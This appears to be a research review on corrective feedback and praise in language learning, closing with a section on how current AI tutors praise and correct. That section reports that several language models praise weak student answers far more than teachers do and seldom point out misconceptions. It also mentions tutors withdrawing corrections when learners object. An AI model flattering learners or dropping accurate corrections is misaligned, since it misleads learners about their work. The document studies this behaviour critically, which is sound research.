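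Newer statistical methods may help show which kinds of correction last. According to *Meta-analysis of Second Language Research with Complex Research Designs* (2024), the classic methods can't readily show how a factor of interest interacts with the main features of a study's design. This makes it hard to tell whether the gap between recasts and self-correction prompts grows or shrinks from the first test to the last.

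### Are recasts and self-correction prompts comparable?

Goo and Mackey (2013), in *The Case Against the Case Against Recasts*, argue that researchers should stop comparing recasts with other types of correction. They cite more than 60 studies over two decades, many of which linked recasts to learning, and say the case against recasts is based on a few flawed experiments. Lyster and Ranta (2013) replied in the same journal issue with *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research*.

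Goo and Mackey's most important objection is that some corrections lead to more practice than others. A student who hears "Kiss—you need past tense" will usually try again, while a student who hears "Followed" often won't. If the first student scores better later, the extra attempt might be the reason. Goo and Mackey would control for this by making all students try again after a correction, or none of them. Goo did so in a 2012 experiment, in which one group heard recasts and another heard a grammar rule after each error, with no chance to repair it. The two groups did equally well.

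Lyster and Ranta answer that the extra attempt is part of a self-correction prompt, and that teachers want to know whether prompts as a whole work better. Recasts also have an advantage, because the student hears the right form every time. The extra attempt doesn't always lead to more learning. In a laboratory study by Lyster and Izquierdo, students could try again after self-correction prompts but not after recasts, and both groups learned equally well. Lyster and Ranta also criticize Goo's experiment, saying they have never heard of repeating a rule after every error as a promising method of correction.

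Goo and Mackey also object that students in these experiments often receive one kind of recast but several kinds of self-correction prompt. Lyster and Ranta reply that the students received more variety, not more correction, and that recasts vary too. But they concede that variety may be part of what makes self-correction prompts effective. If so, a tutor that says "Try again" after every error may do worse than its developers would expect from the average results for self-correction prompts.

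Another complaint is that many of the classroom experiments included grammar teaching and tested forms that students had already met. Lyster and Ranta defend both choices. They say that in the better experiments every group, including the one without correction, does the same lessons and tasks, so correction is the only difference. (The New Zealand experiment doesn't meet this standard, because its third class skipped the tasks.) They also see little point in correcting forms that students have never met, since it is unclear how students could attempt them in conversation.

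The two sides are partly asking different questions. Goo and Mackey want to know why a correction works, and for that purpose they are right that the usual comparison mixes withholding the answer with giving the learner an extra attempt. Someone choosing between the two replies can still use the comparison, because in practice a prompt to self-correct also gives the learner that extra attempt. But it doesn't show that withholding the answer is what helped. A recast followed by "Can you say that again?" might work just as well.

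Lyster and Ranta say that the advantage of self-correction prompts has been smaller than they predicted, and that the research is too varied to support general claims for any one type of correction. They advise teachers to mix types, because recasting what students already know wastes an opportunity, and asking them to produce what they haven't yet learned doesn't work.

### What changes the result

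This advice depends on knowing what a student knows, and there is some evidence that prior knowledge matters. Lyster and Ranta describe an experiment by Ammar and Spada with children learning English. Children with high pre-test scores gained equally from recasts and self-correction prompts, while those with low scores gained more from prompts. Although weaker students are less able to correct themselves, all of the children had been taught the form they were practising, so even the low scorers had some knowledge to draw on. They may simply have needed a clearer signal that they had made a mistake. This explanation fits other studies that Lyster and Ranta cite, which found that recasts work best for learners with good working memory, strong literacy or close control of their attention.

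Pointing out a problem may not be enough, however. In a study of 74 university students of Spanish, summarised by Ellis and colleagues, Leeman told one group that there was a problem without correcting it. On later tests, this group did no better than students who had received no feedback. Students who heard recasts did better, and so did a group that received no feedback but heard the right forms with extra emphasis. Recasts may therefore help partly by making a form easier to hear, whether or not learners realise they are being corrected.

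The best kind of correction may also depend on the grammatical feature. Yang and Lyster taught past tense forms to 72 Chinese university students. Prompts to self-correct worked better than recasts for regular verbs such as "walked", but the two worked equally well for irregular verbs such as "went". This may be because the change from "go" to "went" is easier to hear than the ending of "walked". On this evidence, a tutor might recast "Yesterday I go to the museum" but prompt the learner to self-correct after "Yesterday I walk to the museum".

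Schenck's results complicate this by suggesting that explicit feedback helps when a feature is complex in meaning or structure, and that recasts work better than implicit self-correction prompts such as "Sorry?" when a complex feature is also unlike anything in the learner's first language. That makes sense if learners need to see a difficult form before they can produce it. But Schenck had only 13 studies to divide among several types of feedback, features and levels of proficiency, so some of these comparisons rest on one or two experiments.

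Younger learners gained more from correction than older ones in Lyster and Saito's meta-analysis, where age accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the between-group effects. Longer teaching also went with larger effects, which averaged 1.13 for treatments of more than seven hours and 0.57 for those of one to three hours. But two of the three long studies had the youngest learners, aged 10 to 12, who received 7.5 and 9 hours of teaching, while in two of the studies with adults the teaching lasted 90 minutes. There are too few studies to separate the effect of age from that of length, but Lyster and Saito think age is the more likely explanation, partly because an earlier review of language teaching in general had found that less instruction could be more effective.

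Whether learners were studying a language that people around them used or a foreign one made little difference (0.74 against 0.70), but the type of test mattered more. The average between-group effect was 0.97 when learners could speak or write fairly freely, 0.70 when the task forced them to use the form, and 0.45 when they only had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. This order may seem surprising, since a learner who remembers a correction can easily apply it to a grammar exercise. Lyster and Saito suggest that people remember best under conditions like those in which they learned, and these learners had received their corrections while talking. Only five studies used the freer tests, so this finding is also uncertain.

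Researchers know less about when to correct. Li, Ou and Lee (2025), in *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning*, review the work on immediate and delayed correction. Researchers have defined both terms in different ways, and the few experiments that compare the two kinds of correction have not found a clear difference. There is no strong evidence for or against a tutor waiting until the end of a learner's story to mention verb errors.

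### The case against correcting grammar

Some researchers think the search for the best correction is misguided. In *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, Truscott (1996) argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar in students' writing altogether. He claimed that research had found correction ineffective, that nothing about how people learn languages suggests it should work, that it does significant harm, and that the arguments for keeping it are weak. He did not dispute that accuracy matters. By the time Mohebbi interviewed him about the article in *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*, it had 2,480 citations.

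Truscott extended the argument to speech in 1999. Lyster, Lightbown and Spada (1999), in *A Response to Truscott's 'What's Wrong with Oral Grammar Correction'*, accepted that giving effective feedback is difficult but said that teachers should not abandon it. Most of the classroom experiments in Lyster and Saito's review came later, and their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that oral correction does nothing. The large effects on freer tests count especially against that claim, because they suggest that learners did more than memorise rules for an exam.

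*A Research Synthesis of Unfocused Feedback Studies in the L2 Writing Classroom* pooled 40 studies in which teachers corrected a range of errors in students' writing instead of one chosen type. Correction helped on tests soon afterwards, and the benefit appeared to grow with time. But only ten of the 40 studies included figures for a later test, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker than the evidence for a short-term one.

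Truscott has since narrowed the claim. In *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, he says that correction is ineffective, judging only by research on the main aims of language teaching under realistic conditions. This version is harder to refute with the experiments described so far, because in most of them a teacher corrected one or two forms intensively, for a few hours at most, during tasks designed to produce those errors. Ordinary teachers correct many kinds of error, each rarely, over months.

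His claim that correction is harmful has received less attention. According to *Every Advantage has its Disadvantage* (2025), reviews of feedback on writing have focused on its benefits and largely ignored its side effects. Experiments that measure only grammar scores would miss students who had started writing shorter, safer sentences to avoid correction.

DeKeyser's 1993 study of Dutch-speaking pupils learning French was closer to ordinary teaching than most. It lasted a school year and covered whatever errors came up in normal lessons. One teacher corrected errors as often and as openly as possible. The other was supposed not to correct errors but sometimes did so inconspicuously. The pupils, who were about 17, took a written test and three speaking tests (an interview, a picture description and a story).

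DeKeyser found no significant difference between the two classes overall, which is what Truscott would predict. But the study was small (25 pupils according to Ellis and colleagues, 35 according to Lyster and Saito), so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The second teacher's occasional corrections would also have narrowed the gap.

The classes did differ in who benefited. Frequent correction helped most when pupils already had good marks, a talent for languages, low anxiety or a strong wish to succeed for outside reasons such as grades. If that is right, an average effect close to zero may hide gains for some pupils and none, or even losses, for others, and heavy correction helps struggling pupils least. With so few pupils and so many traits to compare, some of these patterns could be due to chance, and a single pair of classes can't show which.

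## When do praise and criticism help learners, and when do they harm?

In DeKeyser's year-long study, frequent correction worked best for pupils with low anxiety. This suggests that learners react to a correction as a judgement of their work, as they do to praise, and not only to the information it contains. Psychologists have studied reactions to praise and criticism mostly with puzzles, drawings and schoolwork, so their findings apply only indirectly to a learner who says "go" instead of "went".

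### Why feedback can make performance worse

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 131 studies comparing people who received feedback on a task with people who did not. Feedback improved performance by an average *d* of 0.41, but in more than a third of the 607 comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

To find out what separates helpful feedback from harmful feedback, Kluger and DeNisi compared averages within a smaller set of 470 effects. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, reproduce many of the results, including these:

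| Feature of the feedback or the task | Average effect when present | Average effect when absent or slight |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Feedback comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback is meant to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Feedback threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
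| The task is very complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Hattie and Timperley label the first row as feedback on correct and incorrect answers, and conclude that feedback works better when it tells people what they got right. But Kluger and DeNisi were asking whether the feedback included the right solution. The row is therefore a reason for tutors to supply answers, but it doesn't show that they should talk about successes more than mistakes. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the good results for self-correction prompts in language classes, because feedback without a solution could be as little as a score, while a prompt like "Kiss—you need past tense" contains a useful clue.

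Kluger and DeNisi attribute the pattern to where feedback directs attention. People compare their performance with a standard, such as a target score, and if they fall short they usually try harder. If that doesn't work, they may look more closely at the details of the task or start thinking about themselves ("Am I any good at this?"). Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback became less effective as attention moved from the task towards the self. This would explain why praise does almost as badly as threats to self-esteem, since "You're brilliant" and "You're hopeless" both make learners think about their own worth instead of the task.

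The theory fits the table, but the table compares different studies. If researchers used praise with harder tasks, for example, task difficulty could explain some of the poor result for praise. Many of the studies also took place outside classrooms.

### What the feedback is about

Hattie and Timperley sort feedback into four levels. Task feedback is about whether the work is right or what it lacks ("'Go' should be 'went'"). Process feedback is about how to do this kind of work ("You're talking about yesterday, so look for a past form"). Self-regulation feedback prompts learners to monitor themselves ("You know the past tense. Read your sentence again and check the verb"). Feedback about the self evaluates the person ("You're a great student").

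Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback about process and self-regulation is the most helpful for learning something deeply, and that task feedback helps when learners can use it to improve their strategies. Feedback about the self helps least because it contains so little information about the work. Teachers often mix it with task feedback ("Good boy, that is correct"), and Hattie and Timperley think this weakens the correction. Their best evidence is an experiment by Ruth Butler, who found that pupils learned from written comments alone but not from praise, marks, or comments with marks.

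The levels don't quite match the kinds of praise in Kamins and Dweck's work. A comment on effort would usually count as process praise, but Hattie and Timperley list "Great effort" alongside "Good girl" as feedback about the self. They do so because the phrase includes no information about what the effort achieved. A tutor could therefore avoid praising ability, as many parenting books advise, and still fill its replies with praise from which the learner learns nothing.

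The effect of feedback also depends on how confident the learner was beforehand. According to research by Kulhavy and Stock that Hattie and Timperley describe, correction has the most effect on learners who were confident but wrong, because they spend longer working out why. Learners who were only guessing tend to ignore feedback and need more teaching instead. If this is right, a tutor that avoids contradicting confident learners withholds correction when it would help most.

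Hattie and Timperley averaged 12 earlier meta-analyses and put the effect of feedback at 0.79. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) went back to the individual studies, some of which had counted more than once in the earlier figure. They found an average of 0.55 across 994 effects from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants. The average fell to 0.48 when they removed 35 extreme values, the largest of which came from a review of music as a reward for schoolwork. One effect in that review was 11.98, which is hardly believable for any kind of teaching. About 17% of all the effects were negative.

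They also sorted some of the effects by how much information the feedback contained:

| Kind of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Right or wrong, with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information feedback | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

High-information feedback also explains why the mistake happened or how learners can catch it themselves next time. For the museum sentence, it might be "'Went', because this was yesterday. When you start with a time word, check that the verb agrees with it." The large gap between the rows fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory.

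The exact figures are less reliable. Wisniewski and colleagues used the studies' abstracts to classify the feedback, which the abstracts don't always describe fully, and half of the effects date from 1985 or earlier. Studies without a control group had larger effects than controlled ones (0.63 against 0.42), and journal articles had larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36). The studies also range from gymnastics to foreign languages. The first row covers prizes and penalties as well as praise, so 0.24 is not an estimate for praise alone. Hattie and Timperley cite reviews that found an effect of about 0.1 for praise.

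*A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) covers only feedback given through digital tools, which is closer to AI tutoring. The average effect across 116 interventions was 0.41. Even simple feedback, such as whether an answer was right, worked better than none.

Feedback also affects whether learners want to continue. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect on motivation of 0.33, but 21% of the effects were negative. Most of the harmful interventions were rewards or punishments that carried little information. Motivation matters particularly for praise, since people rarely praise children to teach them facts.

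### Praise for ability and praise for effort

*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports the most influential experiments on this subject. In the first of six studies, 128 American children aged 10 to 12 worked individually with an experimenter on sets of ten puzzles that required finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. After the first set, the experimenter told every child "Wow, you did very well on these problems" and claimed that the child had solved at least 80% of those attempted. Some children also heard "You must be smart at these problems", others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and a control group heard nothing more.

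The children then said what kind of problem they would like next. Three options offered a chance to do well or look clever, and the fourth offered problems "that I'll learn a lot from, even if I won't look so smart". The children then did a much harder set, and the experimenter told all of them that they had done a lot worse. Finally, they did a third set, as difficult as the first.

| Result | Praise for being smart | Praise for working hard | Control group |
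|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred problems that would let them do well or look clever | 67% | 8% | About half |
| Wanted to take the problems home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Enjoyed the problems (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Change in problems solved, first set to third | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

The wording of one sentence of praise made a difference of about two problems out of ten. The averages and spreads that Mueller and Dweck report imply a *d* of about 1.35 between the two kinds of praise, far larger than most effects in education. Praise for being smart lowered scores relative to the control group about as much as praise for hard work raised them.

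Mueller and Dweck think the children learned how to interpret their scores. Children told that a high score meant they were smart could take a low score to mean they weren't, while those told it meant they had worked hard could decide to work harder. When the children explained their failure by dividing a disc of 36 segments among several causes, the hard-work group gave 12 segments to lack of effort and the smart group gave 5.

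Praising children's intelligence seems to reduce their enjoyment and persistence only after they fail. In the second study, 51 children heard the same praise but answered the questions before trying any hard problems, and the groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Children told they were smart still preferred problems that would let them do well. Earlier researchers, who had mainly studied children who were succeeding, had even found advantages in praising ability. In one experiment that Mueller and Dweck cite, children told they had excellent ability in mathematics improved more than those told they had worked hard.

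The design leaves out some comparisons that a tutor's developers would want. Every child was told they had done very well, so the study compares kinds of praise but doesn't show what happens without any. The praise was also inaccurate for many children, since the average child had solved 5.2 of about 8 problems attempted. Nobody taught the children anything after their failure, so the study doesn't show what happens when a learner hears "You're good at this" and then gets a clear explanation of the next mistake.

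### Did the results hold up?

Mueller and Dweck replicated their main finding in three more of their six studies, but with small groups: about 30 children per group in one study and about 16 in the other two. Li and Bates later tested the finding in three studies with 624 children aged 10 to 12. In their abstract, quoted by the education blogger David Didau, they report that praise for intelligence "failed to harm cognitive performance". They also found that children's beliefs about whether ability can change were unrelated to their school grades.

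Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked not so much* (2020) defends the original work. It notes that the new studies took place in China, and argues that researchers who repeat an experiment have a lot of freedom in designing and analysing it, and may want it to fail. But the original researchers had the same freedom and might have wanted their experiment to succeed. The difference in country is a better objection, because norms about praise and effort vary between cultures. If that explains the result, however, the effect doesn't hold for children in general, and developers whose tutor has users in many countries can't rely on it.

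The dispute went beyond a single experiment. Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching "Growth Mindsets" to Motivate Students* reports that schools had adopted programmes based on Dweck's theory, some with good results and some with none. Bates worried about the millions of dollars spent on researching the theory. The programmes teach students that ability can grow, so their failures are stronger evidence against the wider theory than against advice about praise.

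Corpus and Good summarise studies outside the laboratory that support process praise. In one, toddlers whose parents used more of it had better school results in fourth grade. In another, children whose parents praised them as people for their daily schoolwork were more likely to avoid challenges six months later. But parents who praise strategy may also read to their children more or help more with homework, so these studies can't show that the praise caused these outcomes.

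It seems safest to treat the original effect as real in some settings but probably much smaller on average than the first study suggested. Developers lose little by avoiding "You're so smart", but replacing it with "You worked so hard" is less clearly an improvement. Corpus and Good report that adolescents in particular may take praise for effort as a consolation prize, and that it works mainly for students who don't see effort as a sign of low ability. Corpus and Good prefer praise for strategy, such as "What a clever approach!", which also shows learners what to repeat.

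### Inflated praise

Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) tested the effects of excessive praise in *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"* They asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 to copy a painting by Van Gogh. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter. One version said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", another left out "incredibly", and a third did not mention the drawing's quality. The children then chose which pictures to copy next, knowing that they might make mistakes on the difficult ones but would learn a lot from them.

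Children with low self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures after the inflated praise than after the ordinary praise, while children with high self-esteem chose more. The usual explanation is that "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard. A child who doubts she can meet it again protects herself by choosing something easy, while a confident child enjoys the chance to repeat the success.

In the same paper, adults who read descriptions of children gave inflated praise about twice as often to those with low self-esteem. They presumably meant to be kind, but these children were the most likely to react badly to it. Brummelman and colleagues also observed 114 parents as they watched their children do timed arithmetic. About a quarter of the parents' praise was inflated, and children with low self-esteem again received more of it.

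The drawing experiment measured one choice on one day. In a later study that followed 120 children, Brummelman and colleagues (2017) found that inflated praise from parents predicted lower self-esteem afterwards. This supports the idea that the harm can last, but the study comes from the same research group and was observational, so other differences between the families could explain the result. Neither study shows how much the children learned.

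An AI tutor usually has no measure of a learner's self-esteem, and it may be most likely to exaggerate its praise for learners who constantly apologise for their mistakes. On this evidence, "That's a good sentence" is a safer reply to them than "That's an absolutely amazing sentence!"

### When praise helps

In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (2002), Henderlong and Lepper reviewed research on how praise affects intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. They argued that praise learners see as sincere helps if it meets several conditions. Corpus and Good have since checked these conditions against newer research.

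To help learners, praise should link success to something they can control, such as their strategy. It should also leave them feeling that they are acting by their own choice. "It looks like you really enjoyed that project" does this, but "If you keep that up, you'll be a math superstar!" doesn't, because it makes the learner's next effort a way of earning approval.

Henderlong and Lepper also thought that praise should make learners feel capable without relying much on comparisons with others. Praise for being the best in the class is pleasant at first, but Corpus and Good report that it reduces children's motivation later, because it teaches them to judge success by whom they have beaten. "You've really learned how to solve these problems" remains true even if a classmate does better. An AI tutor with only one learner can still invite comparison by saying that most students find a problem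 hard.

Their last condition is that praise should express standards the learner can reach. Specific praise does this better than general praise because it shows what counts as good work. In an experiment in primary school mathematics lessons, specific praise kept children on task more and improved their opinion of their own abilities. Accuracy also matters. In another study, children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance had lower achievement and more symptoms of depression. This result is a correlation, and unhappy children may judge praise differently, but it doesn't support the idea that inflated praise is harmless.

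These conditions are about motivation, so they don't contradict the finding that praise barely affects achievement. Praise can keep someone practising even if it doesn't teach them anything. Hattie and Timperley cite a review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan in which people who had received positive feedback were more likely to return to an activity and said they found it more interesting. Students also like praise. In one survey of adolescents, 64% wanted quiet, private praise for good work, 26% wanted it loud and public, and 10% wanted their teachers to say nothing. But Hattie and Timperley warn against assuming that students benefit from feedback because they want it, and the warning applies equally to developers who ask learners to rate their tutors.

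### What praise for easy work implies

Suppose two pupils solve a very easy problem, and the teacher praises one warmly but only tells the other that the answer is right. Meyer and colleagues used situations like this in a series of studies from 1979 onwards, and found that adults and older students thought the teacher considered the praised pupil less able. They reason that a teacher wouldn't make a fuss over an easy success without having expected the pupil to fail.

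Students also use criticism to infer what a teacher thinks of a pupil's ability. Hattie and Timperley report that when a teacher criticised a failure but reacted neutrally to a success, older students concluded that the teacher thought the pupil had high ability but hadn't tried. Younger children took praise as a sign of high ability and criticism as a sign of low ability. Most of these studies asked people to interpret a teacher's behaviour, so they show what people can infer from praise, but not how much it changes later learning.

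Hattie and Timperley cite a study in which teachers gave weaker students more personal praise. Corpus and Good describe research on a bias towards giving minority students vaguely positive feedback, which leaves them without information they need to improve. Teachers may do this out of kindness or fear of seeming prejudiced.

This is a problem for any rule that adjusts praise to the learner's level, including Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excess praise. If a tutor decides that an adult beginner is weak and calls "My name is Ana" superb, the praise may score as justified, but Ana may still infer that the tutor expects little of her. It would be safer to confirm that the sentence is right and give her a harder one.

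### Does correction discourage language learners?

Language learners have a particular reason to dislike correction, because speaking a new language badly can make an intelligent adult sound like a child. *Foreign Language Classroom Anxiety* (Horwitz, Horwitz and Cope, 1986) introduced a questionnaire that researchers still use to measure anxiety about language classes. One of its 33 statements expresses the fear that the teacher is ready to correct every mistake.

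More anxious learners tend to perform worse. Teimouri, Goetze and Plonsky (2019), in *Second Language Anxiety and Achievement*, pooled 97 reports on nearly 20,000 learners and found an average correlation of −0.36 between anxiety and achievement, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance in achievement. Anxiety may hold learners back, but struggling with a language can also make them anxious. The figure also covers anxiety about languages in general, not about correction. It therefore doesn't show that learners would do better if teachers corrected them less.

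In an experiment by Sheen, *Recasts, Language Anxiety, Modified Output, and L2 Learning* (2008), learners of English received recasts of their errors with "a" and "the". Those with low anxiety later did better than similar learners who received no correction, and better than anxious learners who received the same recasts. The less anxious learners were also more likely to correct what they had said. This agrees with DeKeyser's result, even though his teacher corrected openly and a recast is one of the gentlest corrections. Anxious learners may therefore need more than softer wording. Perhaps worry leaves them with less attention, so they might miss a subtle correction more easily than a plain one.

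Most learners tell researchers that they want correction. For *Cultural Differences in Student and Teacher Perceptions Concerning the Role of Grammar Instruction and Corrective Feedback*, Schulz (2001) surveyed foreign-language students and teachers in the United States and Colombia. In both countries, large majorities of students wanted their teachers to correct their spoken errors, but the teachers were considerably less enthusiastic. The Montreal recordings showed that teachers do let many errors pass.

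Learners can sincerely say in a survey that they want correction and still resent the fourth interruption of a story. They may also disagree about the form correction should take. Hattie and Timperley cite a review in which students from more collectivist cultures, including parts of Asia and the Pacific, preferred indirect feedback, while students from countries such as the United States preferred direct feedback. Still, the surveys undermine the assumption that a tutor pleases learners by letting errors go.

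In studies outside language learning by Van-Dijk and Kluger, as described by Hattie and Timperley, positive feedback was more motivating for tasks that people wanted to do, and negative feedback for tasks that they had to do. Hattie and Timperley suspect that the benefit of negative feedback is short-lived, because people may later avoid the task. Someone learning Italian for pleasure can close the app more freely than a student with an exam next week.

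The effect of criticism also depends on the learner's confidence. People who believe they can succeed often respond by aiming higher, and some seek criticism out, while people who doubt themselves are more likely to blame their ability and lose motivation. Criticism that doesn't tell learners what to do next, such as "That's wrong", is of little use to either group, and it leaves those who doubt themselves with only their mistake to think about.

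### Criticism with high standards and reassurance

In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) studied students who have a reason to distrust criticism. A Black student whose essay gets harsh comments from a white teacher can't be sure whether the essay was weak or the teacher was prejudiced. A teacher who fears seeming prejudiced may praise too much.

Black and white students at Stanford University wrote letters in praise of a favourite teacher, supposedly for publication, and attached a photograph, which showed the reviewer their race. Some later received only critical comments on their drafts. In this group, Black students rated the reviewer as more biased than white students did and were less motivated to revise. For others, the reviewer added that the comments reflected high standards and that the student could meet them. Black students in this group responded as positively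 as white students.

Cohen and colleagues call this combination "wise" feedback. In their first experiment, it worked better than adding praise for the draft. In their second, it worked better than mentioning high standards without the assurance. So the students needed a believable reason for the criticism and reassurance that the reviewer didn't think them incapable, not just something pleasant beforehand.

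Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in real classes in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*. In their first experiment, 44 American seventh-graders wrote essays about a personal hero, and their teachers added critical comments as usual. The researchers then attached a note in the teacher's handwriting to each essay. Half of the notes said that the teacher was giving the comments because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The others said only that the comments were meant as feedback. The teachers didn't know which note each pupil received.

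| Pupils | Revised the essay after the neutral note | Revised it after the wise note |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 17% | 72% |
| White | 62% | 87% |

With 44 pupils in four groups, each percentage is based on about 11 children, so a few pupils deciding differently would have changed the percentages a good deal. In a second experiment, the wise note improved the quality of the final drafts. Across the two experiments, the benefits were generally greater for Black pupils, especially those who trusted their school least. In a third experiment, teaching high school students to see criticism as a sign of a teacher's high standards and belief in them raised Black students' grades.

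The 2014 experiments repeated the finding with learners of different ages and in more natural conditions, but Cohen took part in both projects. Larger trials by other researchers would better show how often one sentence can have such a large effect. The main effect seems to come from removing a particular suspicion, so it could be small for learners who already trust their teacher. Experiments with human teachers can't settle whether learners suspect an AI tutor of underestimating them, or whether they would believe a program that said "I know you can do this".

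### Must encouragement and correction trade off?

In the wise feedback experiments, the teachers kept all their criticism and the students became more willing to work, so criticism can accompany encouragement without discouraging students. Whether it does depends on what the encouragement claims. "Your essay is excellent" conflicts with "Your argument has a gap in the middle" because both are judgements of the same essay. The more the teacher means one, the less the student can believe the other. "You can fix this" is about the future, so it is compatible with any number of errors.

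Encouragement can still distract learners from the correction. If Kluger and DeNisi are right, a learner who first reads two sentences about their talent will be thinking about that talent instead of the work. Marks may have similarly distracted Butler's pupils from useful comments. A tutor that corrects a learner thirty times in a conversation also can't say it believes in the learner every time. The pupils in Yeager's study received one note, apparently from a teacher who knew them.

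Correcting less may sometimes be worthwhile if it keeps a learner practising. A beginner who gives up after a week learns less than one who continues for a year with an easy-going tutor. None of these experiments both followed learners for long enough and varied praise and correction enough to show when correcting less is worthwhile. Research has found that anxious learners gain less from correction, but not what would help them gain more.

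Telling learners how they have improved avoids most of these problems because the encouragement is also information. In Kluger and DeNisi's comparison, feedback that showed people how their performance had changed since earlier attempts had about twice the average effect of feedback that didn't. A tutor could answer the museum sentence with "It's 'went'. You got 'saw' and 'bought' right today, and last week you were missing both." Nobody in these studies tested that exact reply, but it gives the learner the correction and a reason to keep going that they can check is true.

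## How well do current AI tutors praise and correct?

A tutor has to recognise learners' errors before it can tell them what they got wrong and what they now get right. Current models do this well for ordinary English grammar. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, 15 sentences containing 39 errors typical of biotechnology students. Every model corrected at least 38 of them.

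The models in that test had instructions to find and explain every error, which a learner chatting about a museum hasn't asked for. A tutor that can find the error may still praise the sentence, withdraw the correction when the learner objects, or correct so discreetly that the learner misses it. Researchers have measured these failures mainly in mathematics, science and computing, and less in language learning. The newest models they tested came out in the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

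### Praise for weak answers

In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared teachers' feedback with feedback from three low-cost models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They used 3,041 answers that 79 computer science students at a Spanish university had written in real assessments. Each model received the question, the student's answer and the teacher's ideal answer, and produced scores and a short comment.

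| Share of comments containing | Teachers, all answers | Models, all answers | Teachers, answers graded 0–2 out of 10 | Models, same weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 63.7% | 78–87% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| A misconception pointed out | 15.0% | 5–7% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion for improvement | 15.8% | 75–92% | 3.3% | 60–77% |

When answers were very weak, the teachers praised much less and pointed out misconceptions twice as often. The models also praised less but pointed out misconceptions no more often than usual. A student who had misunderstood a concept would typically learn from the models what the answer had left out, but not that the idea behind it was wrong.

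The models' total scores correlated with the teachers' grades at about 0.8, so the models had not simply mistaken weak answers for good ones. DeepSeek graded about half a point lower than the teachers on average, yet 84% of its comments contained praise.

These percentages depend on keywords. Zhao and colleagues counted a comment as praise if it included wording such as "you cover" or "correctly", and as pointing out a misconception if it included wording such as "confus" or "incorrect". They checked a sample by hand, but under this method "You correctly mention unit tests, but everything else is missing" counts as praise, although it is accurate and useful. "A container shares the host's kernel, so it isn't a virtual machine" might not be counted at all, because it corrects a misconception without using any of those words. The models' comments averaged 23 to 28 words, against 59 for the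 teachers', which left less room for a diagnosis. The difference in emphasis is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a program to rate the comments' sentiment from −1 to +1. The teachers' comments averaged −0.07 for the weakest answers and +0.45 for the best. The models' comments on the weakest answers averaged between +0.17 and +0.26. Students who read only the models' comments would have had trouble telling a failing answer from a decent one.

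An older model adjusted its praise more to students' marks. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied comments that GPT-4-0613 wrote for 70 statistics students in Munich after a mock exam. They coded 276 comments by hand and found personal praise such as "Well done!" in 68%. Students with full marks received such praise far more often than students with zero marks. The exam platform's developers had instructed the model to "consistently use positive, motivating language", so they were partly responsible for how much it praised.

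### How much praise is too much?

Counting compliments doesn't show whether the learner deserved them. Vennemeyer and colleagues propose a three-step measure of excess praise that is meant to do so. In the first step, GPT-5.4 labels each sentence of a reply as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or no praise, and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. The sum of the strengths for each kind of praise is its amount, *P*.

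The second step estimates how much of each kind the learner deserved:

*W* = 3.22 × σ(−1.34 + 4.23 × (*V* − *E*)).

Here *V* is the quality of the learner's contribution and *E* is the score expected of that learner, both between 0 and 1. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the warranted praise rises with performance but levels off. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies as excessive or not, and the team chose the constants to fit part of that set.

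The third step counts any amount by which *P* exceeds *W*, and the final score is a weighted sum of these amounts for the three kinds.

Suppose an engineer with an expected score of 95% on simple word problems solves one. Then *V* = 1 and *E* = 0.95, and the formula allows 0.79 of each kind of praise. For a five-year-old with an expected score of 10% who solves the same problem, it allows 2.97. If the tutor replies with two sentences of outcome praise, rated 0.5 and 0.7, the total of 1.2 is 0.41 too much for the engineer but within the child's limit. If both had got the problem wrong, the engineer would have deserved 0.02 and the child 0.47.

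The formula has a separate allowance for each kind of praise, so a tutor could praise the engineer's talent, method and answer at 0.79 each and still score zero. Most engineers would find that much praise excessive for a simple sum.

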